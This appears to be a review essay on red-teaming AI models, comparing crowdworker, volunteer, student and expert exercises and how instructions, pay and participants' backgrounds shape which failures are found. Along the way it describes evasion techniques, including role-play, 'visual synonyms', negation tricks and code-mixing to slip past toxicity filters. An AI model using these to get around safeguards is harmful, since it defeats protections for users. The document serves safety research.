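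The lack of role-play in the crowdworkers' attacks is harder to explain by their instructions alone. Anthropic's staff found that they could use role-play to exploit the RLHF model's helpfulness. The crowdworkers needed it less, because about 70% of their attacks went to plain or prompted models, which had not been trained to refuse, so a direct request might well have worked. They also did not know which model they faced, so they could not easily learn the weaknesses of one type. But role-play was also missing from the 7,871 attacks that went to RLHF models, probably because the crowdworkers lacked the staff's experience with the model. Skill also mattered among the crowdworkers, since some were consistently much better than others at drawing out harmful answers.

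Other failures were absent because the models of the time lacked the capabilities that make them possible. A chatbot that cannot read email, for example, cannot follow instructions hidden in one. Sparrow did read web pages and might have followed instructions planted in them, but none of its rules covered this and the workers did not control the pages. An exercise of the same design on a model that uses tools might therefore find failures that these workers could not have found. Copyright is a less clear case. Ganguli and colleagues note that experts who tested the image generator DALL-E 2 reported copyright and trademark problems, which Anthropic's exercise neither uncovered nor considered.

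### Image models and the question of who confirms a failure

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) looked for harmful images rather than harmful text. Its participants were volunteers competing for places on a leaderboard and a chance to publish, not crowdworkers. The first round ran from July to October 2023. Participants wrote a prompt that had to look innocent, saw up to 12 images from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, and submitted any harmful image. Some described red liquids that the model drew as blood, and others exploited the models' tendency to ignore words such as "not".

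Of the 214 people who tried the system, 88 submitted a total of 1,518 prompt-image pairs. Five professional raters then judged each pair, and they disagreed sharply with the participants about some kinds of failure.

| Failure type | Images so labelled by participants | Images so labelled by at least three of five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 3 |
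| Violent or graphic | 322 | 214 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 38 |

Participants reported stereotypes in more than a quarter of the images, but the majority of raters saw them in almost none. A developer who kept only the failures that most of Nibbler's raters confirmed would have concluded that the models had a problem with nudity and gore, but hardly any with bias. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experience strongly affect what they see as a stereotype, and acknowledge that their 14 raters were probably less diverse than the participants. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) cites a similar finding for chatbots, that members of the stereotyped group rated the same conversation as more harmful than outsiders did.

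As in Anthropic's exercise, a few people did much of the work. One participant tried 7,161 prompts, more than half of the total, and supplied about 37% of the submissions. The organisers limited that person's weight in their analysis. They also multiplied scores by a measure of variety, which gave entrants a reason to look for more than one kind of failure, but the dataset remained unbalanced. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025) reports that after four rounds it had 3,748 distinct prompts, with eight times as many in the sexual category as in the hate category.

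Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, then used almost the same interface with a very different group. They worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab, and paid students to attack a mixture of image models. The students were not selected for skill in attacking AI, but they attended workshops first, and lecturers supervised them and checked their submissions. The students submitted 26,139 pairs of prompts and images.

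In this dataset, stereotypes and bias were the most common failure type, and sexually explicit images were relatively rare. The students also reported failures that the form had no category for. One model, asked for an Ewe surgeon (the Ewe are an ethnic group in Ghana), drew a white man operating on a sheep. Another drew Diwali with the imagery of Holi, a different festival. Students objected to pictures of the Indian flag used as a blanket and of Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday, which breaks a local taboo in Ghana.

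Not all of these are clearly safety failures. Drawing a surgeon as a sheep's vet is plainly an error, but a model that draws people fishing on a Tuesday when asked to has followed its instructions. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how a model should respond in such cases, and the number of new failure classes the students found depends partly on the answer.

The contrast with Nibbler has several possible causes besides nationality. The workshops encouraged students to use local metaphors and symbols. The research team gave supervisors weekly feedback urging students to draw on their own lives, and circulated monthly examples of original and repetitive submissions. The image models were also partly different. Only 83 prompts appeared in both datasets, and much of the Nibbler material that resembled nothing in the new dataset came mainly from one person.

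Unexpectedly, prompts that referred to a particular culture were more common in Nibbler (74%) than in the newer dataset (58%). Nibbler's references were disproportionately to art, and artists' names were among the words most closely associated with its sexually explicit images. The students referred more to food, places, rituals and social life. Counting cultural references would therefore rank the two datasets in the wrong order for studying how models depict everyday life in Ghana or India.

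### Newer datasets in other languages

In the 2025 and 2026 datasets, people still find the kinds of failure that organisers point them towards, and they recognise failures within their own experience. But insults and other obviously offensive content do not dominate every group's findings. None of the newer datasets described here repeats Anthropic's open-ended exercise on a recent model, so they don't test whether paid Americans given the same instructions would now ask for code or try role-play.

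Several newer exercises decide in advance which kinds of failure to look for. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 48 master's students in Rome attacked a model for two hours, mostly in Italian. The organisers divided them into groups and assigned targets such as gender bias, privacy violations, invented facts and attacks on infrastructure. These targets covered some kinds of failure that Anthropic's workers had missed, but the exercise shows little about what the students would have tried on their own. The students were also taking a course on AI and robotics, so they were hardly typical of the public.

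*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) describes the HausaSafety dataset, which covers four risks relevant to Nigeria, including local fraud schemes, tampering with electricity meters and the manufacture of a local type of gun. The researchers chose the risks themselves and employed native Hausa speakers to write the prompts in natural language while keeping the intended meaning.

Writers had more freedom in *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026). Data collectors in Nigeria wrote harmful requests about subjects such as local government, regional conflicts and social harms specific to their culture. The researchers kept them from seeing JailbreakBench, a widely used English set of harmful requests, so that they would not imitate it, and later discarded any request that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, refused too easily. Native speakers translated and adapted the remaining 343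 requests for seven African languages, replacing Nigerian places and institutions where necessary.

One of the requests concerned forging the results of West African school examinations. On Anthropic's 2022 list this would count as non-violent unethical behaviour, the category in which attacks had succeeded relatively often. This type of failure was already known, but an American worker would be unlikely to know the names of the examinations or to see how a model responds to them.

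Akinode and colleagues classified each answer as a refusal, a successful attack or a "deflection", in which the model neither refused nor did what the user asked, often because it had not understood the request. Switching from English to African languages affected some models differently from others.

| Model | Successful attacks, English | Successful attacks, African languages | Deflections, English | Deflections, African languages |
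|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 3.4% | 10.3% |

The success rate per prompt more than doubled for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, but fell for Grok 4.3, an xAI model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, refused much less often, but deflections accounted for nearly all of the difference, so counting every non-refusal as a failure would have badly overstated its weakness. The scores are also less certain than they would be in English, because the judge model's ratings matched those of native speakers less often in languages with little training data.

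Mixing languages can also help an attack get past automated filters. Many of the students in the study by Rastogi and colleagues combined English with a local language, as they would in conversation, which required no knowledge of filters. The researchers translated the mixed prompts into English and ran both versions through Perspective API, a tool that detects toxic text. Of the prompts it flagged in English, it missed about a quarter in their mixed form.

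Governments have begun to organise work of this kind. In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held a multilingual exercise for the Asia-Pacific region, which *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls the first of its kind. It covered nine countries and ten languages and used a list of cultural biases drawn up for the region, according to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). Because the exercise targeted cultural bias from the start, its findings are little evidence of what participants would have looked for unprompted.

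Datasets like these are still unusual. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) notes that most red-teaming datasets rely on English prompts, and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) describes human red teamers as particularly scarce for Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Many researchers use machines instead. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) started with 300 harmful questions, used a language model to rewrite them in persuasive forms, and used Google Translate to put the resulting 1,800 English prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi and Marathi, for a total of 9,000 prompts in five languages. The translation added no new subjects, so a request about a Punjabi wedding custom or a local moneylending fraud would appear in the Punjabi set only if it was already in the English one.

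## How instructions and pay change what people look for

Organisers influence what crowdworkers find through the instructions they write and the work they pay for. Researchers have tested the effect of instructions experimentally, though the largest experiment used an AI model as the attacker. The evidence on pay is weaker because none of the exercises described here compared two payment rules with similar workers.

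### What instructions contain

For their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues examined 228 exercises and methods and identified 13 ways in which their instructions differ. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it defines the subject, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine concern the exercise around it:

- the expertise that red teamers need
- the system they attack and how they reach it
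- what they may and may not do
- their role, such as attacking or judging
- how organisers define success
- the format for reporting results
- limits on time or attempts
- whether everyone works at the same time
- incentives

Each of these varies widely. For example, some exercises gave people 30 minutes and others two weeks.

A single line in the instructions can keep workers from reporting a whole class of failures. The instructions for Facebook's early chatbot exercise, which Feffer and colleagues reprint, told workers to "disregard any spelling, grammatical or factual errors" when they marked the chatbot's replies. A worker who received dangerously wrong medical advice in polite language would have had no reason to mark it as a failure.

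Suggestions can also steer people. Anthropic's 2022 instructions suggested that workers ask the assistant what it thought of people from different cultures, lead it off topic into inappropriate remarks, ask it for help with a crime such as robbing a bank, or have it discuss something in the manner of an extremist. The most common tags in the resulting dataset, such as discrimination, hate speech and violence, closely resemble this list. Workers might have chosen these subjects anyway, and there was no comparison group without the suggestions to rule this out. The suggestion about extremists is close to role-play, which Anthropic's staff found effective but did not see in the workers' attacks. Since the workers had at least a hint of this technique, a lack of suggestions does not explain its absence.

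Feffer and colleagues found that people usually receive a goal, often with suggested strategies and a list of forbidden actions, while programs typically receive a role to play, a required output format and an assurance that no ethical or legal limits apply. Instructions for people also tend to name a specific subject, while those for programs more often ask for harm in general. A study that compares people with programs therefore usually compares two sets of instructions as well.

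### A simulation with 45 sets of instructions

Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of wording using instructions from five real exercises, run by Anthropic, Facebook, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. One rewrite of Anthropic's text kept its structure and encouragement to be creative, but now suggested asking the assistant to take over a stressed user's decisions.

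The same model, GLM-4.7-Flash, then acted as the attacker and wrote 100 attacks for each set. The first drafts failed, so an automated method called PAIR refined them. The researchers tried the refined attacks on five models whose weights anyone can download. They made 22,500 attempts, and 20,812 gave usable results. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success. The table shows the success rate per attempt.

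| Kind of harm | Broad instructions | Medium | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, attacks succeeded least often at the medium level, but the higher success rate at the specific level came entirely from psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, success fell as instructions became more specific. The researchers suggest that models are well defended against well-known dangers, so attackers told to pursue one get more refusals. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions covered physical harm in general, but 5.3% when they specified making the poison ricin.

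This result is consistent with the experiment on Sparrow's predecessor, in which workers assigned a specific rule got the model to break it more often than workers with a general goal did, because the two studies measured success differently. The earlier experiment counted how often the model broke one particular rule, and people with a general goal rarely targeted that rule. In the simulation, an attack with broad instructions could succeed through any harm the attacker chose. Broad instructions can therefore produce more successes in total while leaving a given type of failure almost untested.

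Another problem with the results on specificity is that the subject of the instructions changed along with their level of detail. The broad instructions on autonomy concerned people's ability to make their own decisions. The medium ones concerned the misuse of intellectual property, and the specific ones asked for a long passage from a named novel. The drop from 18.9% to 15.3% might mean that specific instructions work less well, or only that it is hard to get these models to recite that novel. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it used only one example per kind of harm.

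### Examples and definitions

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples, and 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may trigger refusals.

However, the examples and definitions came with the original texts. The researchers did not add or remove them at random, and there were only five texts. Anthropic's had examples, Facebook's had definitions, the UK institute's had both, and the other two had neither.

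Much of the difference associated with examples and definitions could depend on a single pair of texts, Anthropic's and Facebook's. The UK institute's text belongs both to the pair with examples and to the pair with definitions, so it cancels out when one pair's average success rate is subtracted from the other's. If each text supplied about the same number of usable attempts, the success rate must have been about 13 percentage points higher with Anthropic's text than with Facebook's (2 × (21.7% − 15.1%)). That is more than the difference associated with examples (7.3 points) or definitions (3.6 points). The two texts also differ in other ways. For example, Facebook's specifically asks for offensive language and limits messages to 30 words. Any of these differences could have produced part of the results for both examples and definitions.

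Instruction length was the strongest predictor of success. Short instructions had a success rate of 18.0%, medium-length ones 14.9% and long ones 19.2%. But when the researchers tested a leading proprietary model on its own, length had no significant effect (p = 0.33), although the other three features still had significant effects. This result therefore doesn't justify shortening or lengthening instructions.

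### Instructions compared with the choice of target

Feffer and colleagues also asked whether instructions matter as much as the model under attack. They used a mixed model, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each instruction feature while giving each target model, kind of harm and original text its own baseline difficulty. The further apart the baselines of the five target models are, the more the choice of target matters, and the same is true of the three kinds of harm.

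The method measures effects on the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Among the five open models, a typical difference between targets (one standard deviation) multiplied the odds by 1.31, which would raise a 17% success rate to about 21%. A typical difference between kinds of harm multiplied the odds by 1.24 (from 17% to about 20%), and one between original texts by 1.16 (from 17% to about 19%). The researchers conclude that the choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of target.

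The choice of harm matters nearly as much as the choice of model only if the models are about equally vulnerable. Adding the proprietary model, which was much harder to attack, raised the figure for target models from 1.31 to 5.7. An effect of 5.7 would raise a success rate from 17% to about 54%. These estimates are also rough, because they rest on three kinds of harm and five texts. The four instruction features together explained only about 6% of the variation in success.

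A stronger attacker, a version of the proprietary model built to write attacks, succeeded more often in a repeat of the experiment, with broadly the same pattern of results. Both attackers were language models, so the results don't capture the effects of boredom, skimming long instructions or worrying about hourly earnings. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations cannot replace research with people. The simulation also measured how often attacks succeeded, but not how many classes of failure they reached.

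### Assigning combinations that people neglect

*STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, used instructions to spread red teamers' effort across a chosen area. For each conversation, a program randomly selected a rule to break, how aggressively to attack, a use to imitate (such as looking for information or entertainment) and, for rules on hate speech and stereotypes, a demographic group. The red teamer chose the topic before starting. One person might have to draw out stereotypes about Asian women through gentle questions while pretending to want entertainment, a combination that few people would choose unprompted.

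To see whether this changed the subjects people covered, the researchers took up to 4,000 conversations from each of several collections and sorted them into 20 clusters. The collections included Anthropic's 2022 attacks, the 2023 DEF CON event, and complaints (conversations that ordinary users of a proprietary model had flagged). The table shows selected results as shares of each collection.

| Subject of the cluster | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Users' complaints |
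|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Racism | 2.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% | 3.9% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 13.5% |

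The instructions clearly changed what people looked for. Bias, racism and medicine make up more than half of the STAR conversations, against less than a tenth of Anthropic's, but requests for help with malicious acts almost disappeared in STAR. The STAR paper argues that its method gives organisers more control without making the conversations more repetitive. It does not argue that the method covers more subjects. The two exercises used different models and people, so instructions may not account for the whole difference.

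The users' complaints didn't resemble any of the red-teaming exercises. Nearly a third of the complaints were about advice and recommendations, which barely appear in the other collections. Many of these users may have been reporting unhelpful answers rather than dangerous ones. But an organiser who writes instructions only from a list of known harms may still miss problems in everyday use.

Assigning combinations of ethnicity and gender also revealed a failure that simpler instructions could have hidden. In STAR, no single ethnic group or gender stood out, but combinations of the two did (p = 0.004 for hate speech and p = 0.016 for stereotypes). The model was more likely to produce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women than about white men. A test of ethnicity or gender alone can miss this kind of pattern. For example, if a model produced stereotypes in 30% of conversations about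 women of one ethnic group and 10% about its men, and the reverse for another group, each ethnic group and each gender would average 20%.

Such detail takes many conversations. Four ethnic groups and two genders make eight combinations, so 100 conversations for each would total 800. Dividing each combination into three age groups would raise the total to 2,400. People can also keep only a limited number of requirements in mind. The researchers warn that strict settings may stop experts from using what they know, and suggest giving experts the settings as starting points.

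### Matching people to the groups concerned

STAR also tested whether it matters who attacks and who judges. The plan was for half of the attacks targeting a group to come from members of that group. These members got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, and outsiders did so in 29%. Members got it to break at least one rule in 41% of conversations, and outsiders in 35%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

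Who judged the conversations made more difference. Annotators from the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For outsiders, *STAR* gives 30% in its text but 39% in its table. The table's figure fits better with the separate results for each rule. On hate speech, the figures were 50% for members of the group and 41% for outsiders. On stereotypes, they were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

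In this exercise, belonging to a group affected whether people recognised a failure, but did not make them significantly better at producing one. An organiser with few members of a group available would gain more by having them judge the results than attack the model. Matching can also leave gaps in coverage. The researchers could not recruit enough non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men, so they collected fewer conversations about those groups than planned.

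### What arbitration changed

Two annotators judged each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave another rating. The researchers kept all three ratings.

Arbitrators usually agreed with parts of both explanations, and their comments showed where the rules were unclear. People disagreed, for example, about whether a story about prejudice promotes prejudice, whether a disclaimer excuses what follows it, and whether bull riding counts as a dangerous activity. An organiser could use these comments to rewrite unclear rules before the next exercise.

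Whether arbitration made the verdicts more accurate is less clear. Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.50 on the full scale and 0.47 on a yes-or-no judgment, about as good as in Anthropic's review. But the researchers don't compare verdicts with and without arbitration, and they judged its benefits only by reading examples. The procedure also leaves some disagreements unresolved. If one annotator chooses "probably broke the rule" and the other "probably didn't", no arbitrator sees the conversation, because the two ratings are only one point apart.

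Red teamers spent 1,614 hours on the 8,360 conversations, or nearly 12 minutes on each. Annotators and arbitrators spent about as long judging them, 1,622 hours in total.

### What each way of paying rewards

Payment rules can lead people to depart from their instructions. The table lists the behaviour each rule makes profitable and whether anyone has observed it.

| Payment rule | Behaviour it rewards | Evidence |
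|---|---|---|
| $7.50 to $9.50 per five conversations (Ganguli and colleagues) | Finishing quickly, whether or not the attack works | Observed: fill-in templates |
| Pay by the hour, at $20 (Ganguli and colleagues) or a local living wage (*STAR*) | Taking time, but not necessarily trying hard | Predicted |
| Bounty of $30 per assigned worker, split among those who succeed (Guo and colleagues) | Persisting with hard tasks and keeping methods secret | Predicted |
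| Prizes for the shortest working prompt (a 2025 contest) | Shortening one attack and avoiding long conversations | Predicted |

Workers on Mechanical Turk earned $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. According to Ganguli and colleagues, they could complete at least two sets of five conversations in an hour, which comes to $15 to $19. A worker who went twice as fast would earn $30 to $38, while one paid $20 an hour would earn no more per hour by working faster.

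Workers could easily speed up by using fill-in templates. With 20 groups of people and 26 letters, the template for insulting terms yields 520 different requests, all in the same failure class. Pay also did not depend on success, so workers lost no pay by repeating a request that the model kept refusing.

Ganguli and colleagues attribute these templates to the piece rate. The arithmetic supports this explanation, but they did not test it by changing the rate. They also paid 17 people on Upwork by the hour, though they do not report whether those people used fewer templates.

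STAR paid its red teamers by the hour so that they would have no reason to rush. Their conversations averaged 16 turns, much longer than those of Anthropic's red teamers, but STAR had also encouraged them to aim for 10 to 15 turns, so it's unclear whether the pay or the instructions made them slow down. Under hourly pay, a worker who makes little effort also earns as much as one who tries hard, and an organiser might have to read the transcripts to tell them apart.

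Guo and colleagues paid a bounty on top of basic pay, split equally among the workers who succeeded. With the usual bounty of $510, ten successful workers would receive $51 each, while a single successful worker would receive the full amount. Helping one colleague succeed would then cost that worker $255.

Workers made more attempts per task against the versions of the model that were harder to attack. The bounty gave them a reason to keep trying, but they might also have made more attempts simply because earlier ones had failed. The study had no comparison group under a different payment rule, so its figures cannot separate these explanations. The bounty could do little to change which failures workers looked for, because the researchers had already assigned each worker ten combinations of system and task type. It also paid nothing for finding a second way to break the same task.

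A prize for the shortest prompt discourages techniques that take many words, such as building up to a request over several messages or inventing an elaborate fictional setting. After a first success, competitors also have a reason to spend the remaining time removing words instead of looking for another failure. A limit on turns has a similar effect. Feffer and colleagues mention a competition that gave no points to entries with more than a set number of turns. The winning entries in such contests may therefore provide little evidence about attacks that need a long conversation.

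Red teamers can also be paid a fixed fee. Feffer and colleagues found payments ranging from $38 for a short session, in KAIST's exercise on stereotypes, to $2,000 for ten hours' work by cybersecurity professionals. The professionals were instructed to concentrate on serious vulnerabilities, as they would for a client. If they found more serious problems than other groups, their skill, fee or instructions could explain the difference.

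Workers also have motives besides money. Ganguli and colleagues report that their workers generally enjoyed the task and wanted to make AI less harmful. Some instructions appeal to this wish by telling people that their work could make AI safer.

### Letting workers avoid distressing topics

Red teamers may have to write about abuse, suicide or racial hatred and then read the model's answers. Before their exercise, Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who had managed the safety of technology company workers exposed to harmful material. Following the interviewees' advice, they warned red teamers clearly about the content and recommended breaks. They did not require anyone to cover a particular topic, and they told red teamers to stay within their own tolerance for risk.

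This freedom protects workers, but it probably also leads to fewer attacks on the most upsetting subjects. Child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common tags in the 2022 data, as one would expect if workers avoided them. But workers might also have thought of these subjects less often, or expected less success with them. Nobody recorded which topics workers considered and rejected, so there is no way to tell from the data how much avoidance contributed.

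Similarly, reviewers saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it. If several people skip the same conversation, the few who read it may be unusually tolerant of such material, and their ratings may differ from those the others would have given.

The reviewers reported little distress. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average rating was 0.31 for "upset" and 0.24 for "afraid", compared with 1.73 for "attentive". These averages come from 49 responses by 15 people. The survey was optional, and anyone who found the work unbearable might have left or not answered. The survey also covered only the reviewers, who worked in a small group with a shared chat channel and daily contact with the researchers. The workers on Mechanical Turk did not have this support.

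How red teamers are paid also affects their welfare. People interviewed by Ganguli and colleagues recommended paying for time instead of setting quotas, because pressure to meet a quota adds to the stress of harmful material. Under a piece rate, workers who stop to recover after a disturbing conversation lose money. They can avoid this loss by choosing milder subjects, so piece rates may unintentionally reduce the number of findings on distressing subjects.

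Assigning topics can show which subjects red teamers avoid, whereas there is no record of this when they choose their own. STAR gave red teamers specific assignments but built in rest and ways to opt out. If an organiser records each refusal, they can see which subjects many people decline, and either offer those subjects to willing people with more support or report that they remain untested.

The STAR results on matching also matter for red teamers' welfare, because drawing out hatred against their own group asks a lot of them. STAR found no significant gain in success from matching, so an organiser who wanted only a higher success rate could leave those attacks to outsiders. Someone from the group would still have to read the results, because outsiders flagged less of the hate speech.

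## What domain experts and community experts find

Specialist knowledge can help a red teamer think of an attack and recognise that the answer is dangerous or wrong. Experts have reported failures that are missing from the crowd datasets of 2020 to 2022, such as copyright problems, errors of religious doctrine and local ethnic stereotypes. But the organisers rarely gave lay people the same task, so it is often unclear whether lay people could have found these failures too.

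### How OpenAI chooses and briefs its experts

OpenAI has brought in outside experts to test its major models since 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains that staff first decide which subjects matter most for a new model, based on its expected capabilities, problems with earlier models and likely uses. They then look for suitable people. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, they included misinformation and bias. OpenAI has also recruited through an open call for domain experts to join its Red Teaming Network.

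Experts have questions to investigate in each subject, such as whether a model gives overconfident answers or invents citations in medicine and law. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often lets experts explore freely. In more structured tests, it may give them particular subjects, a description of who might cause harm and how, and a reporting format. Experts typically record each prompt and answer, rate the risk and explain the rating.

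The version of the model that experts test also affects what they find. They may get an early version without safeguards, one with some of the planned safeguards, or the released product. Testing without safeguards shows what the model can do unrestrained, but some of the failures will disappear before release. A crowdworker who attacks the released product could therefore miss a failure only because it no longer occurs.

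After the exercise, OpenAI staff check each finding against company policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that red teamers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable. The findings OpenAI publishes therefore reflect its own judgement of what counts as a failure.

### Copyright in DALL-E 2

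In the first of these exercises, in February 2022, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to attack DALL-E 2 before its release, according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database. OpenAI later reported risks that included copyright and trademarks, explicit content, bias, harassment and misinformation, according to a summary in the newsletter year2049, *DALL·E 2*.

Copyright was absent from Anthropic's crowd data of the same year, but the workers' lack of expertise is only one possible reason. Workers looking for offensive answers had little reason to report a copied song lyric. An image generator can also add a famous company's logo to a picture unprompted, and most people would recognise it, though it might take a lawyer to say whether the picture broke the law.

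Adversarial Nibbler comes closer to a comparison because its volunteers also attacked DALL-E 2. But the organisers wanted harmful images, so volunteers had little reason to submit an image just because they noticed a trademark in it.

The two exercises overlap on one technique. OpenAI's red teamers found they could get past DALL-E's defences against sexual images with "visual synonyms", descriptions of something that looks like the forbidden thing. Nibbler's volunteers did much the same when they described red liquids that the model drew as blood. They may have read about the technique, but they did not need specialist knowledge to use it.

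Some failures are hard for any individual attacker to see. When OpenAI tried to filter out sexual material, DALL-E 2 produced fewer images of women in general. The drop is visible only in the proportions across many pictures.

### Thinking of an attack and judging the answer

Ahmad and colleagues credit red teamers with several findings on later models, all from 2023 and 2024. They distinguish between two red-teaming jobs, writing prompts and evaluating the answers. The table gives a rough assessment of how much specialist knowledge each finding needed for each job.

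| Finding | Knowledge needed to produce it | Knowledge needed to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, which can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice | None, since the model did it unintentionally | None |
| DALL-E 3 produced self-harm imagery and images suited to misinformation | Probably little | Little for self-harm, more for some false images |
| GPT-4 could write and read text in Base64, a standard way of encoding data | Some familiarity with computing | Little, since a simple program can check |
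| o1 had certain abilities and limitations in developing protocols for biological experiments | Little to ask, more to ask well | A scientist's |

Only the work on o1 clearly required a domain expert, mainly to judge the answers. Subject knowledge can still suggest better attacks. A biologist knows which step of a procedure usually defeats beginners and can ask about that step alone, in ordinary technical language. A lay person is more likely to ask for the whole procedure by name, which a model is more likely to refuse. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, gives a non-scientific example. A platform worried about a chatbot showing pornography to children could ask civil society groups how children usually come across it, and base its attacks on those routes.

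Even with expert red teamers, companies cannot directly test whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material because, as Ofcom points out, possessing or making it is a crime under UK law.

It is unclear whether crowdworkers or an automated attacker would have missed the problems credited to OpenAI's experts, because Ahmad and colleagues do not report comparing the three on the same model. In several cases, OpenAI based automated tests on the experts' prompts. For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 wrote more prompts like theirs, and a classifier checked whether the system refused or adequately rewrote them. That test covered these problems because people had found them first, but an automated attacker working alone might have found them too.

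OpenAI says it has more recently also worked with government specialists at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute to red team its safeguards against biological misuse.

### Faith leaders and ChatGPT

Community experts know a group of people from living among them or looking after them. *Red teaming with faith leaders* (Lutz and Weyl, 2026) describes a one-day workshop at Microsoft Research in which 11 faith leaders from the Seattle area attacked ChatGPT running GPT-5. Four were Jewish, three Muslim and four Christian. They heard a short lecture on language models and red teaming, then wrote 738 prompts covering 126 scenarios. They received meals but no pay.

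All the workshop participants had used ChatGPT or something similar, and two had once worked in technology. They had little training, but they came up with several techniques that professionals use. They invented scriptures and prophets to see whether ChatGPT would accept them, and it often did. They also used role-play, for example by pretending to prepare for a debate. When ChatGPT refused a request, some told it that the refusal had offended them. Anthropic's crowdworkers had not used role-play, but the workshop suggests that people with little training can think of it, at least now that chatbots are familiar.

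The leaders' experience also changed the list of scenarios. Lutz and Weyl first divided users into benign and malicious, but the leaders objected that many people have mixed motives. They added users who might do harm while being entirely sincere, such as someone preparing for an apocalypse or someone who believes they are a prophet. One leader's congregation had suffered a shooting, and some scenarios concerned a person planning an attack on a place of worship.

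Some failures would have been obvious to anyone, such as ChatGPT offering to pray for a priest but refusing to pray for a rabbi on the same team. Others took specialist knowledge to spot. One answer stated that Christianity had redefined "oneness", and a participant recognised that the term refers to a doctrine that most churches consider heretical. A lay reader would probably have accepted the answer. Experts also identified good answers that a lay person could not have judged. A mufti, an expert in Islamic law, confirmed that ChatGPT had used well-balanced sources on child custody.

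The leaders worried about harm to communities as well as individuals. They feared that invented scripture could spread as disinformation and provoke hate crimes, and that an abuser could use an AI-written religious ruling to justify controlling a partner. They also thought that people in crisis might turn to a chatbot and withdraw from their congregation, and that contradictory advice on rituals could gradually weaken shared practices. Reviewers using Ganguli and colleagues' tags could not easily have recorded these harms, which extend beyond a single conversation.

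Most of these community harms are predictions. The transcripts can show that ChatGPT accepted a false scripture, but not that anybody used it against a congregation. The leaders also objected that ChatGPT never directed users to clergy or local religious groups. Such referrals may well matter to a lonely believer, but clergy have an interest in having people referred to them. Lutz and Weyl identified the types of harm by interpreting the leaders' notes and discussions, and other researchers might have sorted the material differently.

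Lutz and Weyl then tested whether an ordinary safety filter would detect such problems. They turned the workshop's scenarios into 671 single prompts, sent them to GPT-4o, and scored the answers with a Microsoft filter for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The filter gave 89 answers (13%) a score above zero. It did not flag an exchange about running up credit card debt to prepare for the rapture, or exchanges in which the user seemed to be experiencing religious psychosis. It scored an answer about matam, a Shia mourning ritual in which people beat their chests, as mildly violent, though a participant had called a response on that subject "fairly balanced".

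Many of the answers outside the 13% may have been harmless, so the figure does not mean that the filter missed 87% of failures. The study also compares faith leaders with a program, not with lay people. Someone with no religious training could see that a user who hears voices may need help.

The researchers also wrote four scorers, which used a judge model to check answers for the leaders' concerns. Only 22.7% of answers directed the user to other people for help. About 15% of all answers did so and mentioned a faith community or religious expert, as the leaders wanted. Another scorer found that 46.9% of answers acknowledged the user's faith, including all answers to Jewish users seeking support. The first author checked the scorers on 120 results, so these percentages depend heavily on one person's reading of what the leaders meant.

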